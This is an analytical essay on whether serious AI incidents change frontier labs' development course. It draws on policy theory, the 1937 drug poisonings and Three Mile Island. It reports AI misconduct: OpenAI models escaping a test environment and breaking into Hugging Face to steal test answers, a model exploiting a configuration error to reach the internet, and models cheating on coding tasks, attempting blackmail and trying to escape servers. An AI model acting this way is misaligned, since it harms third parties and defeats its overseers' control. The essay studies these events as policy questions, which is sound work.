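# Whether a serious AI incident can change the course of frontier AI labs

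## How an incident could change a lab's course, and how to tell whether it did

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. When one of their systems fails badly enough to make the news, the lab may slow down, build something different, spend more on safety, or carry on much as before. How labs usually respond, and how long any change lasts, affects how much learning from failure can protect people.

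In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and slowed part of its training within a month. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many observers called the episode a "warning shot". It is hard to establish whether the episode changed OpenAI's course.

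### Incident, lab, trajectory

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, limits the term to events that cause actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Its explainer *Name it to tame it* calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts near harms and alleged harms. Agarwal and Nene (2025) compare these definitions in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* and reasonably complain that nobody can compare incidents across sectors or countries while definitions differ.

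California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines an incident far more strictly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" must involve one of four things: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model; death or injury after a developer loses control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage); or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Booth reported that the break-in's immediate consequences in July were limited, so it could qualify only as deception of the developer, and lawyers could argue at length about whether escaping a test environment is deception.

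For this question, an incident is best defined broadly, as an event in which an AI system or another hazardous technology causes harm or plainly comes close to causing it. Some of the most consequential events on record were near misses. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts' survey of such events in other industries, rates the harm from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island as too small to measure.

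Nobody can properly count the cases that fall under the broad sense. Agarwal and Nene found that the existing archives depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, and four named people had submitted about half of them. Known incidents are largely the ones that reached a newspaper, which are presumably also the ones most likely to provoke a response, so any figure for the share of incidents that changed something would be too high.

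"Frontier lab" is easier to define. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains one and has annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, the Washington think tank, estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft as well as the three labs named above. With so few companies at the frontier, one lab's decision can shift the whole field, and each has reason to watch the others.

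A lab's development trajectory is how fast it builds more capable models, what it builds, how it divides its resources, and its conditions for releasing the results. A lab can change one of these without changing the others.

### From a failure to a decision

An incident can change a lab's course most directly by changing how the lab understands its own systems. OpenAI at first saw the July break-in mainly as a security problem, which called for better defenses. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI later concluded its models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Better defenses don't remove that tendency, so the later diagnosis points to changes in training. This kind of change requires no outside pressure, but the lab must be willing to examine its models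 closely and accept what it finds.

Staff can also press for a change, and an incident may help them even if it teaches the lab nothing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account that, months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and the company added no security measures. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 28 September, after the break-in had become public, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced safety concerns. Two episodes that also differ in other ways prove little, but they fit the idea that an incident makes a lab more likely to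 heed staff who were already warning of risks.

Customers can put pressure on a lab by cancelling contracts, and investors can do so by attaching conditions to their money. Insurers have a less direct influence. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that American carriers have been asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions, which remove damage caused by generative AI from commercial liability policies. A business whose policy carries such an exclusion has to pay for the damage itself, and may become choosier about whose model it uses, but that is still far from direct pressure on a lab. The July incident also didn't cause the boom in these requests, which Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, attributes to the new standard wording and the general spread of AI. A lab's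 peers can apply pressure too. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that calls were growing for the company to explain how the hack had happened.

The political route is longer. In AI Impacts' sketch of this process, activists use an event to argue that a technology carries serious risks, public support grows, policymakers feel the pressure, and the resulting policies shape the industry for decades. Political scientists call an event that sets off this process a focusing event. Any of these steps can fail. The July incident "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology" within two days, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), but calling for curbs is easy, while passing a bill takes months, during which voters and legislators turn to other concerns.

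Regulators, police and courts can act sooner because they already have their powers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, or face civil penalties. So if an incident leads a lab to add a stricter promise to its framework, California can enforce that promise. The lab cannot quietly remove it later, because it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Marcus argues that the ignored staff warnings would be the first exhibit in any suit against OpenAI,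 a risk that a lab's lawyers can foresee before anyone sues.

### Signs that a trajectory has changed

A lab can express concern without changing what it does, so changes to its training runs are better evidence that an incident altered its course. OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to release in its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. However, outsiders know about training runs mostly from the company that does them.

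Anyone can check a release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra, its next major model. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

If labs regularly published how they divide computing power and staff between safety and everything else, that would be a very good sign of whether an incident had changed their course. The figures they do publish need careful reading. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That is a substantial amount, but it is not a fifth of the company's computing power, and without a figure for the previous system, readers can't tell how much the share used for monitoring has changed.

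Conditions for release tend to outlast pauses, since they also apply to the next model. Labs set them out in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of capability to the safeguards the lab promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For models at the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A lab can rewrite its own framework, so a binding rule is the firmest sign that its course has changed, though it takes the longest to appear.

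Any of these signs may point to a delay, a redirection or a stop. On a graph of capability against time, a delay moves the curve to the right and leaves its shape alone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it had resumed under tighter security by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That is a delay in pace, even if the new security stays. (It may also be a shorter delay than the calendar suggests, if researchers used the weeks to prepare the next run.)

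A redirection changes what the lab builds or where its resources go, possibly without slowing it down. Permanently moving computing power into monitoring would be a redirection. A stop means giving up a line of development altogether, as Italy did when it closed its nuclear plants after Chernobyl. A stop can also be small. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that took part in the July break-in, but this stopped only that one model, which the company had never intended to release. News reports often blur these distinctions. Ortutay's entry on GPT-6.1 Astra says "halts rollout" in its heading but describes a delay in its text.

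### What would have happened anyway

The effect of an incident is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose a lab decides in May to suspend training for three weeks in August while it moves its chips to a new building. In July one of its AI agents deletes a hospital's appointment records. In August the lab announces a three-week pause "to strengthen safeguards", and newspapers correctly report that it stopped training after the accident. But the accident had no effect on the length of the pause, because the lab would have stopped for three weeks anyway. If the lab had extended the pause to five weeks, the accident would have accounted for two of them. And if engineers used the three weeks to build a permission check that the agent had lacked, the accident changed the lab's safeguards but not its pace.

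OpenAI's August slowdown presents the same difficulty, except that nobody outside the company can see the original schedule. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) tied the pause to the break-in. OpenAI gave two separate causes, the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", and the April 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for a model at that level. OpenAI would probably have slowed down somewhat in August even if the July test had gone perfectly.

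The dates partly separate the effects of the break-in from those of the Astra finding. On 21 July OpenAI was already tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", more than two weeks before it announced its doubts about Astra, so the break-in explains those controls. OpenAI says another rule, which extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, followed the Astra finding of 7 August. For the two-week pause and the postponed run, it cites both causes without saying how much each contributed. The causes may also be linked. OpenAI's finding that it could not rule out Critical capability was a judgement, and a company that has just lost control of one model may well read an ambiguous test of the next one more cautiously.

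Motives can also be mixed. A lab gives up less by pausing when it is already short of chips. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. At the time, the company had so little computing power to spare that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

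Outsiders can also miss a real effect. If an accident leads a lab to drop a secret plan to speed up, outsiders see a steady pace and conclude that the accident changed nothing.

Four questions keep these errors in check, and they work for a reactor or a gene-therapy trial as well as for a chatbot:

1. What was already under way? Plans, laws and trends that predate the incident cannot be its effects. OpenAI (2026) published its framework for complying with Californian and European rules on 28 May, nearly eight weeks before it disclosed the break-in. American utilities, likewise, had cancelled many planned reactors before Three Mile Island.
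2. What changed? The answer should name a training run, a date, a budget, a condition or a rule.
3. How long did it last? Astra's release followed within about five weeks of the announced slowdown, whereas some nuclear policies have lasted for decades.
4. Did competitors change too?

Asking whether competitors also slowed down is a rough test of whether the accident caused the change. If a lab that had no accident slows down in the same month, a new law or a shortage of chips may have caused both slowdowns. Or the accident may have frightened both labs, which would make its effect larger than it first appeared. Only evidence about why each lab acted can distinguish these explanations. Competitors' responses also determine how much a change at one lab matters to everyone else. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others while the most capable models arrive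 on nearly the same schedule. Altman wanted rivals to join any pause, and Siddiqui noted how hard it might be to get them to agree.

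## The arguments over whether a warning shot would change anything

Many people who worry about AI expect governments and labs to change course only after a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger credible to people who had discounted it. Others expect such an event to fade from attention like any other bad news. The dispute is mostly about how societies react to shocks, which political scientists have studied since the early 1970s by looking at events such as oil spills, hurricanes and reactor accidents.

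### How disasters become laws

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event strictly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that harms a particular place or group or reveals the possibility of greater harm to it. The public must also learn of the event at practically the same time as policymakers. Officials and companies often hear of a problem first and can decide how to present it, but they lose that advantage after an oil spill.

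Birkland found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then often try to spread the issue to a wider audience or to contain it. The outcome depends partly on who has already organised. Environmental groups and oil companies are ready to fight over an oil spill, but the potential victims of hurricanes have hardly any lobby, so a bigger disaster need not bring a bigger reaction. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, focusing events also work differently at different times and in different fields. These findings mainly concern attention, however, and a subject can dominate the agenda for months without any law passing.

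John Kingdon, who popularised the term "focusing event", tried to explain how attention turns into law. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health or transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem it would solve. A "policy window" opens when an event or an election lets someone bring the three together. It soon closes, because officials decide they have dealt with the matter, or fail and give up, or the event drops out of the news. If nobody has a workable proposal by then, the opportunity to act is lost.

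Kingdon thought that disasters have little effect by themselves. In his view, they mostly reinforce a worry already at the back of people's minds, give an early warning that later evidence must confirm, or add to a run of similar events. He argued that the size of the reaction depends on how worried people already were and how many finished proposals already existed. The opportunity to act may last only a few months, though a law passed in that time can remain in force for decades.

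The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to a problem tends to follow a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists and interest groups care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident the problem can be solved quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They grow discouraged or bored, and eventually another issue takes over. Downs thought this happens to problems that hurt only a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit many people, and stop being exciting to watch. But he added that agencies and programmes founded during the alarm tend to survive it.

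Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put much more weight on those survivors. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argue that some policy fields spend decades under a "policy monopoly", a small circle of officials, companies and experts who run a subject with little interference because the public has a favourable image of it. Once that image worsens, critics can take the matter to other committees, courts or state governments. The publicity brings in more critics, and the old arrangement may collapse within a few years. The new institutions then become just as hard to change. If this is right, most incidents change almost nothing, a few change an enormous amount, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to which they will be. One of their main examples is nuclear power, whose American critics had been gaining influence for years before Three Mile Island.

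### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling "Elixir Sulfanilamide", a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet liquid related to antifreeze that destroys the kidneys. No law required safety testing, and the company had checked only the product's flavour, appearance and smell. Within weeks the elixir killed more than 100 people, about a third of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered most of the stock, but only because the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

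A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. The Senate passed one version in 1935 and another in March 1937, but both stalled in the House, where members disagreed over which agency should police advertising. The bill would have extended the law to cosmetics and medical devices, allowed factory inspections, and made false claims of a cure easier to punish, but it would not have required anyone to test a new drug before selling it.

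Congress added that requirement because of the deaths. In November 1937 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, sent Congress a report on the poisonings and asked for a licensing system for new drugs. Congress passed a weaker rule. The act that President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938 required a manufacturer to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but allowed it to start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

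So the poisonings explain the safety clause and probably the act's timing, but little of the rest of its text. Some bill might have passed anyway, because Congress had settled the dispute over advertising in a separate law in March 1938. The clause has lasted, and Congress strengthened it in 1962 by replacing the 60-day rule with a requirement that the agency approve each drug. The 1962 law followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. Like the earlier act, it began with a different purpose, as a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959. Although thalidomide was unsafe, the law's main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked, an idea already in Kefauver's bill.

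Both cases closely fit Kingdon's theory. But the 1937 case was an easy one, because chemists identified the poison within days, the guilty company was small, and nobody argued that safety tests would let a foreign rival take over the drug industry. A reformer who expects the same result after an AI incident has to explain how it would happen without those advantages.

### Having the proposals ready

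People who put their hopes in a warning shot tend to reason as Kingdon did. Governments find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that nobody has seen. After an incident, politicians can respond to something that has happened instead of acting on a forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument before the July break-in, writing that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on enough detail about the danger to write rules that would address it.

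On this view, the useful work comes before an incident. Advocates can draft bills, settle who would investigate, and ask politicians and labs to say in advance which events would make them act. After an incident, everyone involved has a reason to interpret it in whatever way suits them. A lab that promised in March to stop training if a model copied itself to an outside server cannot easily dismiss such an event in July as a minor bug.

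The ozone treaty is a good precedent for such preparation, and it took no deaths to bring it about. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole. However, the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes and had come to support limits, whereas the frontier labs have no comparable substitute to sell.

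ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a less encouraging precedent. Within a year, Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, and governments had met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks, but the declaration they signed was not binding.

### Whether people would recognise one

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers the hope for a warning shot a fantasy, and a callous one, since it means hoping for a disaster. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has worked out that this would minimise costs and suffering. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a bad software update, and a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have settled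 on another explanation or lost interest, and people might be arguing about end-of-life care instead.

Birkland has remarked that the phrase "focusing event" suggests something blurry coming into focus. Elmore argues that the danger may stay blurry for anyone who has no prior picture of it. She says ChatGPT worked as a warning shot on her because she already knew the arguments over whether a machine could ever master language. Unlike most people who tried ChatGPT, she responded by leaving her job in another field, and she founded PauseAI US within months.

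Causes are not always so obscure, though. OpenAI itself disclosed its models' part in the July break-in. Elmore's hospital story supports compulsory reporting and giving investigators access to a lab's records, since both would help reveal the cause sooner, but it is a poor argument against drafting rules in advance. She and the people she criticises agree that the work has to be done before an incident. They disagree over whether that work should be persuading the public or preparing policy, and Kingdon's theory suggests that a reform needs both.

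Another worry is that small failures teach people to ignore the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written in August 2025. AI models had already cheated on coding tasks, tried to blackmail their operators in tests and tried to escape from laboratory servers, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each of these things happened in the least worrying way possible, rarely and in contrived scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that when a model tries a little harder, it will not be news, and that by the time one succeeds, the story will be old. Many of their examples came from laboratories, but the break-in at Hugging Face had a real victim, so it is a fairer test of their prediction.

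The essayist Gwern Branwen, writing about Bing's "Sydney" chatbot, which threatened its users, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a warning shot by definition does no terrible harm, an observer can infer either that disaster was close or that the danger was overblown, and a company with a product to ship will prefer the second interpretation. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, 2012) supports the idea that people can draw either conclusion. In its experiments on decisions about hurricanes and other hazards, people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more cautious when they saw it as one that almost had. The first accounts of an AI incident may therefore strongly affect how people respond to it.

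Even an unmistakable disaster might draw attention to the wrong danger. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they think humanity would not survive a failure of that kind to learn from it. Any accident that people can learn from will therefore involve a weaker system, and people will blame that system's particular flaws. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a bioweapon, the labs could say that the world needed better AI for pandemic defense, or a smarter model that would be harder to trick.

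But an event can provoke action against a danger it doesn't resemble. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban work on superintelligence. This reply is uncomfortable because people with other plans could use the disaster just as easily.

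Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pandemic may have started in a laboratory, yet by August 2025 governments had still not agreed on a global ban on such research. This failure is striking but may not be typical. Nobody has established how the pandemic began, so it lacked the clear cause of the 1937 poisonings. It also unfolded over years, so it lacked the suddenness in Birkland's definition.

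Their last doubt, which concerns engineers more than voters, is that AI labs cannot trace a failure to a faulty component, so they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Other people think accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who get a real failure to study and reproduce, as air crash investigators do. When OpenAI re-examined the July break-in, it came to blame its models' strategies as well as its own security, which suggests that a lab can learn something from an accident even if it cannot trace the failure to a component.

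### What would move the sceptics

An often-cited figure in this dispute seems to show that people who doubt the danger would barely react to a deadly AI disaster. After severe warning shots, their estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity would supposedly rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The numbers come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, whose journal version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

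In April and May 2023 the researchers paid 22 people to debate the question for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were mainly AI safety researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a practically permanent collapse. They then estimated it again assuming that some event had happened by 2030. The sceptics' median estimate of the overall risk hardly changed during the debate, going from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

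Participants spent about ten minutes on each estimate for most events and about an hour for a few. The table gives the median estimate if each event happens, followed by a slash and the median if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | 10 minutes | 0.25% / 0.10% | 32% / 22% |
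| Two AI disasters within three years, the second far larger | 10 minutes | 0.32% / 0.10% | 37% / 23% |
| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 1.30% / 0.10% | 17% / 23% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 10 minutes | 0.25% / 0.15% | 20% / 12% |
| Nearly the same finding | 1 hour | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |

The well-known 0.25% therefore applies to a single disaster. For two escalating disasters (at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion), the sceptics' estimate rose as high as 1.30%, thirteen times their starting point. The researchers asked about two events twice, and for both, the sceptics' estimate was about four times higher when people had an hour to think instead of ten minutes. They asked about the single disaster only with the ten-minute limit, so 0.25% may well be too low.

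The concerned group moved the other way and, after an hour's thought, considered humanity safer in a world with two escalating disasters than in one without them. This may be because they expected governments to react. During the study, three of them lowered their estimates because regulators and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A sceptic similarly argued that a limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm. A small rise in someone's estimate may therefore mean that they expect a strong reaction to offset much of the added danger.

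Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately about a disaster and about an enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030, but not about how policy would change after a disaster. The concerned group gave the pause a 5% chance and the single disaster 17%, which suggests that they didn't expect such a disaster to lead reliably to a pause. The sceptics gave each a 3% chance. A low estimate of the risk doesn't imply opposition to strict rules. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

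Each group had 11 people, whom the organisers had chosen for their strong disagreement, so these results are weak evidence about voters or legislators. The most transferable result may be that, allowing for how likely each event was, the sceptics would learn most from finding out whether other superforecasters had changed their minds. An incident might persuade people partly by showing them that others they trust are worried too.

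### When a shock speeds up a race

A serious AI incident could also provoke a strong reaction that speeds up AI development instead of slowing it. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It hurt nobody. Americans had heard about Soviet hydrogen bombs, and about a long-range missile test that August, without great alarm, but a satellite passing overhead made them think of warheads. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science teaching and student loans. Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's annual budget from $40 million to $134 million.

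Some of the American response to Sputnik was also planned before the launch. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, and members of Congress were already working on student aid. Funding then followed something like Downs' issue-attention cycle. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4% in 1966 and had fallen to about 1% by 1975, though the agency survived.

An AI incident could have the same effect as Sputnik, because a model that breaks into a company's computers also shows what it could do to an enemy. Officials who fear China might conclude that their country needs more of this technology sooner. But Sputnik was a rival's success, whereas an accident at an American lab is an American failure and gives the government a reason to doubt the product. I expect that difference to matter less if the accident happened in China or the model did something impressive.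 Labs can also argue for moving faster after almost any incident, as they do in Yudkowsky and Soares' bioweapon story.

### What the cases can test

These arguments lead to different expectations about reactors, gene therapy, driverless cars and AI:

- If Kingdon is right, rules that follow quickly after an incident will consist mostly of text that somebody had already written. Where no proposal existed, the result will be inquiries and statements.
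- If Downs is right, attention will fall away once people see the cost of a remedy. Voluntary pauses and promises will lapse with it, while new agencies and laws will remain.
- Baumgartner and Jones would expect many tiny reactions and a few huge ones, with little relation to the number of deaths. The huge ones should come in fields whose public image was already getting worse.
- Elmore's argument implies that incidents with a disputed cause will change little, however many people they hurt, and that the largest reactions will come from people who were already worried.
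- If small failures teach people to shrug, each incident of a given kind will provoke less than the one before. Kingdon's remark about runs of similar events points the opposite way.
- If the Sputnik comparison holds, spending on more capable systems will rise after an incident that shows off a technology's power, especially where a government fears a rival.

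## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the operators didn't realise they were losing cooling water. They cut back the emergency supply because the system seemed to be getting too full, and part of the core melted.

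Very little radiation escaped. The two million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and later studies found negligible effects on their health. But nobody knew at the time that the core had melted. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), an NRC-sponsored history, argues that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known, and that neither the state nor the industry was ready for one.

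A chain of events similar to Three Mile Island's had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but an operator stopped the leak by closing a second valve. Neither the reactor's designer, Babcock and Wilcox, nor the NRC gave other plants an effective warning. Few people outside the industry heard about the incident, and it changed almost nothing.

### The Kemeny Commission and the new rules

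Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter set up a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment had been good enough, but human failures had turned a minor fault into a major accident. Operators had too little training, the control room was confusing, and the companies and the NRC had failed to act on earlier warnings. According to Walker, the members seriously considered a moratorium on new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority.

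The NRC had already stopped issuing permits and licences while it studied the accident. Carter supported the pause but asked the agency to end it within six months, because oil prices were rising and he thought the country could not do without nuclear power. His advisers had expected utilities to finish 38 new reactors by the end of 1982. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* records only 10 full-power licences between 1980 and 1982. Some of the other 28 would have been late anyway, since reactor projects were routinely behind schedule before the accident.

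Many of the new rules dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The NRC required instruments that showed the position of the relief valve, stricter licensing of senior operators, and a direct telephone line from each plant to its headquarters. It also posted at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme it had started in 1977. That expansion fits Kingdon's view that governments respond to a disaster with whatever is already available. The rules on training and control rooms fit his view less well, because they drew heavily on inquiries that began after the accident.

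These rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially where workers had to replace what they had just installed. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared American reactors that were under construction in 1979 with those finished earlier. The later group typically took more than twice as long to build and cost nearly three times as much, excluding interest. But costs had also risen steeply among the reactors finished before the accident. Regulators had been adding requirements for years, some after a worker's candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

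Delay was itself expensive, since a utility that has borrowed $2 billion at 12% owes another $240 million in interest for every year its reactor is unfinished. The accident caused delays and high interest rates made those delays more expensive, so the extra cost cannot be cleanly divided between the accident and the rates.

A new rule gave opponents a way to stop a finished reactor. From August 1980, the NRC would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan, but it could not make state or local governments prepare one. Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, decided in 1983 that people near the Shoreham plant could not evacuate in time, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, got a full-power licence in April 1989, but its owner shut it for good two months later under an agreement with the state.

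### Did the accident end American reactor building?

U.S. reactor orders had collapsed four years before the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Energy Information Administration's yearly figures, although people often say the accident stopped the country from building reactors.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
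| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The main reason for the collapse was that utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never appeared. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but it stopped growing in 1974, after the oil embargo raised energy prices, and then grew far more slowly. Utilities also cancelled coal-fired plants, even though coal had suffered no comparable accident. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't explain the fall in reactor orders from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975.

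Three Mile Island could still have led utilities to cancel reactors they would otherwise have finished. Utilities cancelled a larger share of their reactors in the five years from 1979 on than in the five years before. They had about 203 reactors on order or under construction at some point between 1974 and 1978, and cancelled 46 of them (23%). They had 125 when 1979 began, and cancelled 54 of those (43%) by the end of 1983. The number of cancellations rose less sharply than the share because there were fewer reactors left to cancel.

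The rate of cancellation nearly doubled after the accident, but the accident's effect is hard to measure because the Federal Reserve began a drastic campaign against inflation in October 1979. Banks' prime lending rate reached 21.5% in December 1980, and a recession then reduced electricity use in 1982. Walker blames the cancellations on weak demand, high interest rates, huge cost overruns, delays, protests and, at some sites, shoddy construction. The accident contributed to several of these, but it probably wasn't the main cause of most cancellations.

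Reactor construction in the United States continued after Three Mile Island. Of the 125 reactors in progress at the start of 1979, 51 eventually received full-power licences. The country had 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 at the end of 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from 11% to 19% over the same period.

The Three Mile Island accident may have done more to prevent a revival. Walker quotes an industry leader who said that no utility executive would order a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed". Companies did not apply for licences to build new reactors until 2007, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. By then, the cost overruns of the 1980s had given them plenty of reason to hesitate, regardless of the accident.

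### Why utilities agreed to inspect each other

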